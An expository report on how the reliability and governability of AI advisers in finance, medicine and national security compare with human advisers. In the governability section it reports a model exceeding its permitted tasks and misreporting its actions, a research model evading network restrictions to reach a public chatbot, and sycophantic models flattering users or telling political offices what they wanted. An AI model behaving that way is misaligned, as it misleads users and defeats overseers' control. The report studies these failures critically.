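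In 2026 the same four researchers added a language model, in the working paper *From humans to algorithms*. Its main result, as reported in *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), was that the model responded about three times as strongly to a client's stated risk tolerance as either professional or lay human advisers did. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models' recommendations also varied substantially by chance.

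Greater sensitivity could be an advantage. Bakshi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, and clients who pay for personal advice presumably want it tailored to them. But sensitivity to one answer is useful only if the answer is accurate and the adviser also considers the client's other circumstances. Ross and Lo (2026) argue in *One Size Fits None* that models set the allocation largely from stated risk tolerance, when good advice would draw on the client's full context. They call this pattern "heuristic collapse".

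### What happens when a client's answer changes

Bakshi and colleagues tested the first condition with data on real people. In a US panel survey, 3,712 people chose which of four levels of financial risk they were willing to take, first in 2007 and again in 2009. The second time, 41% chose a different level. Some had good reason to change, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But in another study, which retested people after six months without a crisis, about a third changed their answer by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

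The researchers then took 800 of these households and asked seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, what share of its savings each household should hold in stocks. Each model saw every household twice, with the same age, income and wealth but with answers about risk from two different years.

| Average change in the recommended share of stocks | Range across the seven models |
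|---|---|
| Same prompt, asked twice | 0.6 to 4.2 points |
| First answer replaced by the second, all households | 10.5 to 16.3 points |
| Same, only households whose answer changed | 24 to 35 points |

A client who ticked a different box on a different day could get advice that moved a third of her savings. A developer who checked consistency by repeating prompts would miss this and conclude that the models were very steady. When the researchers reworded the prompt in three ways, the swings changed by no more than 2.5 points, so the wording did not cause them.

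How far should the advice move? A statistical method from psychological testing gives one answer. If part of a stated answer is noise, the adviser should move only part of the way from the attitude she would expect, given the client's circumstances, towards the answer the client gave:

Estimated attitude = expected attitude + λ × (stated answer − expected attitude)

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other facts predict. In the US panel ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.26/0.79, or 0.33. If the facts suggest a client is at level 2 and she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33. A model that changes its advice by 27 points per level should then raise her share of stocks by about 9 points.

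Bakshi and colleagues estimate that discounting of this kind would make the swings 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. The estimate treats every change of mind as noise, although some were real. It also assumes that a model told that the answer is very reliable will show its true view of how attitude should affect advice. The swings themselves don't depend on either assumption.

The obvious remedy is to warn the model that such answers are noisy. The warning made some models' advice more consistent, but these models then gave more weight to the client's age. The recommended stock holding for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%, which overrides what they asked for.

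Having the model ask a clarifying question worked far better. In a scripted test, the model asked the client to confirm her answer before it gave advice. When she corrected a mistaken answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The advice still changed when she confirmed that she had changed her mind. A good human planner might ask the same question without prompting, but the study did not test any planners. According to the study, a human who relied as heavily on one answer would have the same problem.

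### Supply and demand

These tests used tidy client profiles. Choukhmane and colleagues instead asked a demographically balanced sample of 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice, and used the 952 sets of requests that passed their checks. On average, people described their financial situation in 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

The researchers gave these requests to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model when they ran the analysis, and simulated 1,000 people who followed its advice every year from age 22. For each year, they matched every simulated person with a request from a survey respondent in similar circumstances, put the simulated person's figures into the text and applied the advice. They then drew that year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI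 model.

The reference answer here was economists' life cycle theory, which describes how a person should spread spending and risk over a lifetime. By that standard, the advice was broadly sound. Almost everyone in the simulation had saved at least $10,000 by age 30 and held diversified stock funds, with a share of stocks that declined after about age 45. By contrast, the Canadian advisers whom Linnainmaa and colleagues studied favoured expensive, actively managed funds. The difference is encouraging, though no human adviser answered the requests in the simulation study.

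The model's advice was worse in its details. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the advice implied cutting their spending by about half too, even when they had savings to draw on. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of assets, a popular rule of thumb that leaves many people with money they could have spent. The model also rarely recommended rebalancing a portfolio after prices moved.

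Some of these faults came from the requests. When the researchers wrote a structured prompt with full financial details and told the model to act as a professional adviser, the spending advice improved considerably, but the failure to rebalance remained. Bean and colleagues found something similar with patients. In both fields, a test that supplies a complete case overstates the quality of the advice most users will get.

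Choukhmane and colleagues call what people write the "demand" for advice and the model's response the "supply". They separated the two by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. Whichever label was added, the model recommended a share of diversified stocks 0.96 points lower for requests written by women than for those written by men. The female label lowered the share by another 0.54 points, which is a lapse in robustness if gender shouldn't affect the advice. This effect is small, but such differences can accumulate over a working life. In the main simulation, which used no labels, requests written by women led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than those written by men.

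Choukhmane and colleagues also got less consistent results from repeating a request than Bakshi and colleagues did. Over five runs of the same request, the median standard deviation of the recommended share of stocks was 6.5 percentage points. If the variation is roughly normal, two runs would typically differ by about 7 points, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 in the Bakshi study. The studies used different models and different tasks. Bakshi and colleagues gave the model a complete profile and asked for one number, while Choukhmane and colleagues asked for ordinary written advice and had a second model turn it into numbers. That conversion accounted for only a small part of the variation. Free-form advice, which is what most people ask for, is probably less consistent than the Bakshi results suggest.

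Neither study shows what happens when millions of people consult the same few models. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, gave leading models the same portfolio problem for households in 21 countries, using each country's own language. The advice was almost the same everywhere, although the explanations mentioned local conditions. It varied much more by model than by country. If that common advice is wrong for a country, large numbers of households there will be misadvised in the same way.

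### Why readers' ratings don't measure quality

When there is no agreed reference answer, researchers can ask readers which advice is better. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, show what influences such ratings. They prepared three versions of the advice for each of eight financial decisions. An AI system wrote the first in a neutral, analytical style. The researchers rewrote it by hand twice, once in the structured, principle-based style of a certified financial planner and once in the chatty style of an online forum. They kept the facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation the same.

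Each of 285 US adults rated four pieces of advice on ten scales. Some participants saw a correct label for the source, some saw no label and some saw a false one. The recommendation was the same in all three versions, so a perfect judge of its soundness would have given them the same scores.

The participants preferred the planner's style to the AI style on nine of the ten scales, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. They thought the AI version was more likely to mislead someone and to cause financial harm, although both versions recommended the same thing. The preference appeared on eight scales even when the text had no label, so it did not depend on knowing the source. Labels also mattered, though less than style. Participants rated the AI text's overall quality 0.47 standard deviations higher when it was labelled as a planner's than when it had no label.

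Some of these ratings are reasonable, since readers found the planner's version easier to read and clear advice is more useful. But clarity also affected their other ratings. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), which analyses an experiment of the same size and design, reports that people's judgements of the message, its risks and its source were closely associated with their trust in it and their willingness to follow it. Good writing would presumably help a bad recommendation in the same way. The study can't show which feature of the writing caused the effect, because tone, structure and framing all changed together. Participants also had no money at stake.

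In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied with AI advisers that had an extroverted personality, even though those advisers gave worse advice.

The actors preferred AMIE on 25 of 26 measures, which shows that they liked its consultations. That matters to patients, but the evidence that its diagnoses were right comes from the separate accuracy scores, not from the actors' preferences. Even the specialists' ratings deserve some caution. The specialists did not know which consultations came from AMIE, but they could still see its style and may have given it higher marks for long, courteous answers. Reviewers who compare a recommendation with a fixed reference answer have less room to reward style.

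### Which parts of reliability the studies measured

The studies measured the quality of advice far more often than the other parts of reliability, and rarely measured those other parts in people.

| Part of reliability | Results for AI systems | Results for human advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or quality | AMIE studies, Wu and colleagues, Vals AI | the same studies |
| Consistency | Bakshi and colleagues, Choukhmane and colleagues | none |
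| Robustness | Ramaswamy and colleagues, Bakshi and colleagues, Choukhmane and colleagues | none |
| Calibration | none | none |
| Severe errors | Wu and colleagues, Ramaswamy and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |

The gap in the right-hand column makes the consistency results hard to use. We can't tell whether a swing of 30 points in recommended stocks is larger than a human planner's would be, because nobody knows how far a planner's advice would move if the same client came back with a different answer. The noise audits of insurance staff and the professionals' habit of projecting their own preferences are both reasons to expect considerable variation between planners.

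Calibration is the most surprising omission because it would be so easy to include. A researcher who already has physicians and a model working through the same cases only needs to collect a confidence percentage from each.

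## Comparisons in national security and public policy

Testers can't check advice on whether to escort ships through a blockade the way they can check a diagnosis against a later scan, because a government can try only one response and the same crisis won't happen again. They can still measure several things without a reference answer.

| What the tester measures | How | What the measure can miss |
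|---|---|---|
| Consistency between runs | Present the same case again and compare the recommendations | Bad advice that never changes |
| Indifference to irrelevant wording | Change details that should not matter | Bad advice that never changes |
| Agreement with experts | Give experts the same choices | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Quality of reasons | Have experts judge the explanation | Good reasons that had nothing to do with the choice |
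| Accuracy of forecasts | Score the predictions behind the advice | Poor judgement about which outcomes matter |

Only the forecasts are scored against what happens in the world.

### Experts and simulated teams in a Taiwan crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a wargame set in 2026. The experts formed 48 teams that advised the US president during a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. They first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan what to do next. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction. The game offered 21 possible actions, none designed to be the best.

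GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times in each configuration. In the main comparison, the model wrote a discussion among six imaginary experts and then gave the team's choices.

GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. These counts are a poor guide to whose advice is safer, because they treat every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the highest count, but it was also more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically.

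All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The models' discussions resembled the experts' much less than their choices did. Simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. Yet having the model write a discussion before choosing led to more aggressive choices, although this should arguably matter less than the players' characters.

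The researchers told the models to imitate the experts, not to give the best advice they could. A model that chose differently from the experts failed to imitate them, but its choice could still have been better.

All three models are now old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with students on US university courses. Groups of students had played countries and organisations in four simulated crises, choosing from menus of three to six actions. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Random picks from such menus would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the models' agreement in the second round was about what chance would predict. The students weren't experts, though, and two groups of students might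 not have agreed with each other much more often.

### The same question, asked again

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI have tested models on foreign policy without a human baseline. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put 400 scenarios to seven models from 2024. They substituted different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions.

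Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force much more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The options offered also affected the recommendations. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose only between force and no force, it recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. When the researchers added a threat of force as a third option, it mostly chose that. An official who gives a chatbot two options may therefore get more drastic advice than one who gives it three.

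Models also tended to recommend more escalation to the United States and the United Kingdom than to Russia or China. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a summary for policymakers, treats this difference as a bias. It might be one, but countries differ in military power and alliances, so giving them all identical advice could also be a fault. Without a reference answer, the benchmark can't show which differences are mistakes.

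The team's second benchmark measures consistency more directly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. The researchers asked every version of each question five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. In one example, Llama 4 Maverick recommended threatening conventional force in four answers and using it in one, so an official who asked only once could have received either recommendation.

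Models also differed in how often they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. In escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, but no pair did on whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons. A ministry that found no difference between two models when testing them on proliferation could therefore still get quite different advice from them in a crisis.

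Three models recommended nuclear threats or strikes more often when the researchers added two sentences to the scenario, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. It's hard to call this a failure of robustness, because a threat to the state's survival is a good reason to reconsider. The mention of an option that was already available is not a good reason, but the researchers added the two sentences together, so the results don't show which one changed the advice.

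### Whether models favour escalation

Not all wargames support the reputation for escalating crises that language models gained from earlier research. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game at George Mason University in December 2023, adapted from a Taiwan scenario developed at Stanford's Hoover Institution. People made up one US National Security Council committee, and GPT-4 played the other. Human staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

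The human committee threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly tried to calm the situation. The Americans playing China backed down against the human committee, but when they faced GPT-4 they attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups in preparation for an invasion. This is weak evidence that GPT-4's caution invited the attack, because it was a single game, the China players had heard some of the human committee's discussions, and another team might have reacted differently.

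In the game, GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans and a public communications strategy that the human committee had not considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. But GPT-4 ignored parts of some questions, so a committee that relied on it would have had to notice what was missing.

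*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a later George Mason game, held in November 2025, in which ChatGPT played Russia in an Arctic crisis against fifteen NATO defence attachés. Attachés and outside specialists found its mix of legal claims, deniable operations and economic pressure realistic, but thought it more rational and measured than the real Russian leadership. The instructions had penalised escalation, which probably explains some of its restraint. The specialists also complained that its explanations covered what a move would achieve but not why it was better than the alternatives. An official would have the same difficulty judging a recommendation explained this way.

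Results from games between AI players are also mixed. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other or against copies of themselves. No model gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won 75% of those with a deadline, in which it became much more willing to escalate. League and Dawson (2026) write in the War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games.

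League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results from their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The AI players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

The instructions may therefore matter more than any general tendency of the models to escalate. League and Dawson are tentative about this because they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of a model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the type of move separately. The result matters for advice because an official who asks "How do we win this dispute?" may get a far more dangerous recommendation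 than one who asks "What should we do?"

### Why different doesn't mean worse

An AI's departure from expert opinion can reasonably be counted as an error if experts have a good record on the same kind of decision. Nobody has a scored record of managing nuclear crises between the United States and China, so a departure from expert opinion there is not necessarily an error. Experts also disagree with each other, as the noise audits found in other professions.

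A tester should measure how often experts agree with each other before judging how often a model agrees with them. Suppose 70% of expert teams would impose sanctions and 30% would negotiate. Two teams picked at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always recommends sanctions would agree with a random team 70% of the time, so it would score higher than the average expert team. A model that always recommends negotiation would score only 30%, even if negotiation is the better policy.

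Experts may also behave differently in a wargame than they would in office. League and Dawson note that wargames push players towards action in a way that real crises don't. A model that recommended waiting might therefore differ from the experts in the game but resemble the same experts in a real crisis.

Disagreement with experts still has some value as evidence. If a model recommends an attack that almost every expert rejects, an official should want a very good reason before following it, because the experts may know about military limits or political consequences that the recommendation does not account for. Evaluators can also find some faults, such as recommendations that change between identical requests, without comparing the model with experts.

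### Scoring the forecasts behind the advice

Policy advice usually depends on predictions. An adviser who recommends sanctions may expect the other government to back down within six months. A minister can ask human and AI advisers for the probability of that outcome, record their answers, and score them after six months.

Suppose an expert gives a 90% chance that the other side will back down in each of ten disputes, and a model gives 60% each time. The other side backs down in seven. The expert's Brier score is 0.25 and the model's is 0.22, where lower is better. Someone who said 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, the same as the expert. Ten disputes are far too few to decide which adviser to use, but a foreign ministry could collect hundreds of forecasts a year on votes, troop movements and trade measures.

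Lamparth and colleagues point to two 2024 studies that suggest models can help with this work. Halawi and colleagues reported in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* that their system came close to human forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues found in *AI-Augmented Predictions* that people forecast more accurately with language model assistants. Both studies predate today's models, so they can't show whether a current model or a skilled human forecaster is more accurate.

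The forecasts must be about events that have not yet happened, because the outcomes of past events may be in a model's training data. League and Dawson saw a likely example of this problem in a series of Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. Human and AI advisers should also answer on the same day with the same information, since a forecast made a week later is usually easier.

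Wargames can produce scored forecasts faster. Payne had each model predict its opponent's next action, with a stated level of confidence, before choosing its own. Human players could do the same. But a player who predicts a model's actions well might still misread a foreign government.

Even a large set of forecasts leaves two gaps in the evidence about an adviser. If a minister rejects sanctions, nobody learns whether they would have worked, the same selective labels problem as in bail decisions. Forecasts of ordinary events also provide little evidence of how well an adviser would predict the rarest and most serious ones. An adviser who predicts trade votes well may be very poor at predicting nuclear threats, and there have been no nuclear wars to test predictions against.

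A good forecaster can still give bad advice. Two advisers might agree that a blockade has a 20% chance of starting a war but disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. Forecast scores can't settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on what the government values.

### Advice that leaves no record

Evaluators can only score advice that was recorded. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (2026), by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, examines how officials in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom use chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day using them to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his official prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

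The British government released a few of the technology secretary Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts to New Scientist, including a request for podcasts to appear on and a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Human advisers have long influenced ministers in conversations that nobody records, but a chatbot conversation already exists as text, and storing it would cost very little.

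AlgorithmWatch's own tests suggest why the prompts matter. In one, a model drafting replies to two German political offices gave each the answer that office appeared to want, although both had asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. It told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that it favoured caution, stating medium confidence both times. The offices' emails also expressed opposite worries about regulation, so the politicians' names may not have caused the difference.

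In another test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. The model rated the second source as implausible. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent. AlgorithmWatch ran these tests on a small scale and found that similar changes often had no effect, so the tests show that such changes can affect a model's output but don't establish how often they do.

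An official who reads only one reply can't tell whether changing the politician's name or the source in the prompt would have changed the reply. Checking its facts may not help, because each version might cite accurate evidence. If several officials put similar questions to the same chatbot, their matching conclusions could also look like independent agreement. A ministry that kept the prompts could rerun them with the name or source changed to find out which of its briefings depended on those details.

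## Governability: whether an adviser can be directed, corrected and removed

If a ministry discovers that its chatbot's briefings change depending on the politician's name, it can instruct the chatbot to ignore names, ask the supplier to fix the model, or stop using the chatbot. If a bad briefing has already cost money, the ministry can also seek compensation. How well these steps work depends on how governable the chatbot is, and each step needs its own measure.

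| Part of governability | Measure |
|---|---|
| Direction | Share of advice that follows a written standard |
| Correction | Time from finding an error to its disappearance everywhere, and how often it returns |
| Removal | Time and cost to stop using the adviser, and whether a substitute exists |
| Answerability | Whether someone must explain bad advice and pay for the harm |

This division only organizes existing ideas. The Pentagon's definition of "governable" includes switching a system off, and AI researchers have long used "corrigibility" for a system's readiness to accept correction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions for accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe what someone did, a competent body can make that person justify it, and that body can impose consequences.

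### Direction

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave. A tester can write prompts that a particular rule covers, then count how often the answers comply with it.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers in this way, with 20 prompts per rule. The main test checked whether a developer's model follows the developer's own rules when the same model is the judge, which is a low bar. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's result is the least informative, because the rules were written for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, while the models tested were versions of Gemini. All the models tested are now old. *SpecEval* also used prompts chosen to draw out both good and bad answers, so the scores don't measure how often models break rules in ordinary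 use.

OpenAI has since published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. The prompts are simple, everyday requests, and GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because every prompt has equal weight, so a model loses as much for using the wrong tone as for mishandling a medical emergency.

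The choice of judge can greatly affect the results. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged the same 5,000 responses against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the responses and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%, and the two agreed on only about two-thirds of them. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. But in the SpecEval study, averaging three judges gave much the same scores as using the developer's own judge.

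Models sometimes score poorly because the standard itself is flawed. One OpenAI rule told models to respond to imminent danger with disclaimers and generic advice, so judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low scores to the wording of the rule.

Rules can also contradict each other. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec and used a language model to search for conflicts. The model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five of them by hand. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to some code and return only the code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires code that runs. If the original code contains a syntax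 error, no answer can satisfy both. The researchers compared only rules of equal authority, because the Model Spec already ranks rules of different authority.

Professionals don't follow written standards closely either. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn and colleagues, 2003) reported that patients received about 55% of the care that guidelines and experts recommended. That figure isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's 87%, because giving a diabetic patient every recommended test is much harder than answering one prompt in the right style. Departing from a guideline is also sometimes good medicine, for instance when a standard drug would harm a particular patient. Whether an adviser can be directed is therefore better measured by two figures, the share of advice that follows the standard and the share of departures for which the adviser had a good reason.

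### Correction

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The last line of the timeline below comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

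| April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it |
| Thursday 24 | The rollout began |
| Friday 25 | The rollout finished |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI recognised the problem and, late that night, changed the standing instructions that the model receives |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
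| Tuesday 29 | Free users had the old version, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

Correction took about two days counting from Sunday, but at least five counting from the testers' first doubts. Providers have an interest in choosing a later start date, so a fair measure would count from the first recorded warning, even if the provider dismissed it at the time.

OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI now says it should have given more weight to doubts raised by testers, and it has promised to test for sycophancy and to block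 releases over behavioural problems.

Restoring the old version removed the faulty update, but users still like to hear that they are right, so the temptation to tell them so remains. A tester has to repeat the same test on every later version to find out whether an error has returned. The written standard may also be unsettled, since one of the five contradictions that Xie and colleagues confirmed in 2026 concerns sycophantic reassurance.

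In a profession, a correction has to reach people one at a time. In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, suggested that strict control of blood sugar saved lives in intensive care. In 2009 a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that strict control increased deaths, with 27.5% of patients dying within 90 days compared with 24.9% under looser control. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Niven et al., 2015) examined the records of more than 350,000 patients in US intensive care units. It found that doctors adopted strict control slowly and steadily after the first trial, and largely kept it up after the second, through the end of the data in 2012, more than three years later.

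The gap between two days and more than three years is partly due to how easy OpenAI's error was to fix. A single update had introduced the fault, and the company still had the previous version. If a model recommends an outdated dose because thousands of web pages in its training data list it, there may be no earlier version without the mistake. The sycophantic update had reached ChatGPT's users within about a day, and restoring the old version couldn't undo advice that people had already followed.

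### Removal

An employer can dismiss a human adviser, and in licensed professions a regulator can bar the adviser from practising. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru tested how well these sanctions work in their 2019 study *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, which covers all registered financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a complaint that ended in a settlement or a penalty from a regulator. Roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

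About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year, so about 72% were still in the industry a year later (50% + 0.44 × 50%). The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff. Dismissal therefore protected one firm's clients but often passed the risk to another's, even though the records are public. The records are an imperfect measure of misconduct, since some clients never complain and some firms settle weak complaints to avoid the expense of fighting them.

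An AI adviser is easiest to remove before release, when nobody depends on it yet. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. If a client asked an adviser with the same faults to compare mortgage offers, it might apply for one and then tell the client that it had only compared them.

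Astra's predecessor was less deceptive in these tests, so a newer and more capable model isn't always easier to direct. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* suggests this may be because Astra had become less "lazy", meaning it gave up less often on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model persistent while keeping it within its permitted scope. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no failure rate, so outsiders can't judge how strict the standard was or how far the model fell short.

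Stopping an AI system that is already running can take hours. In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline during training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. A hospital could run a drill to measure how long its own staff would take to switch off a faulty adviser.

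A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), because anyone can keep a copy and run it. The developer can release a better version but can't make people switch, much as a medical journal can't make doctors stop using a discredited treatment.

### Answerability

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada said on another page of its website that the reduction didn't apply to travel already completed, and it refused his claim.

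Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

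All three of Bovens's conditions held in this case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, the airline had to defend itself before the tribunal, and the tribunal could order it to pay. Without the screenshot, he might well have lost. Many people who take advice from a chatbot keep no copy and may not realise the advice was wrong until long afterwards.

The decision leaves harder cases open. Air Canada was selling Moffatt a ticket and had put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers' questions. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain may have only a standard contract with its maker, and the terms may tell users not to rely on the answers. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Moffatt's loss was small and easy to calculate. It would be much harder to prove that a chatbot's advice caused a death.

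Human advisers usually have more explicit duties than AI advisers. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a registered investment adviser in the United States, must by law put the client's interests first. A doctor must meet the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and often carries insurance that pays if she falls short of it. These duties don't guarantee payment, because the client still has to notice the harm, prove it and afford the claim. A researcher could compare human and AI advisers by sampling people harmed by each, counting how many received an explanation and how many received money, and measuring how long each took.

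### Proposed scores

Some researchers and standards bodies have tried to make control over AI systems testable. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is a technical specification, numbered TS 8200. It covers both how a controller can observe a system's state, take control and hand it back, and what each transfer demands. Ideally, a transfer happens within reasonable limits of time and complexity and causes little disruption. The specification also describes how to test whether control works. However, it's a framework for design and testing, and a developer's compliance with it doesn't show that people can stop the system in an emergency.

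Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a single figure for military AI agents, the Control Quality Score. It combines six metrics, each from 0 to 1, and equals the lowest of them:

Control Quality Score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

The metrics cover whether the agent interprets instructions as intended, whether corrections change its behaviour, how closely its beliefs match the operator's, how much of its allowance for irreversible actions remains, how recently it reported its state, and what share of a group of agents still responds properly. Taking the minimum of these scores, rather than their average, prevents an agent from making up for ignored orders by reporting promptly.

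The metric for corrections would suit advisers too. It starts from a ratio:

Correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour

Suppose a hospital tells a chatbot to stop recommending a certain painkiller to patients with kidney disease. If the share of these patients who get that recommendation falls from 50% to 30%, the drop is 20 points out of a possible 50, so the ratio is 0.4. An adviser who agrees to the instruction but recommends the painkiller just as often scores zero.

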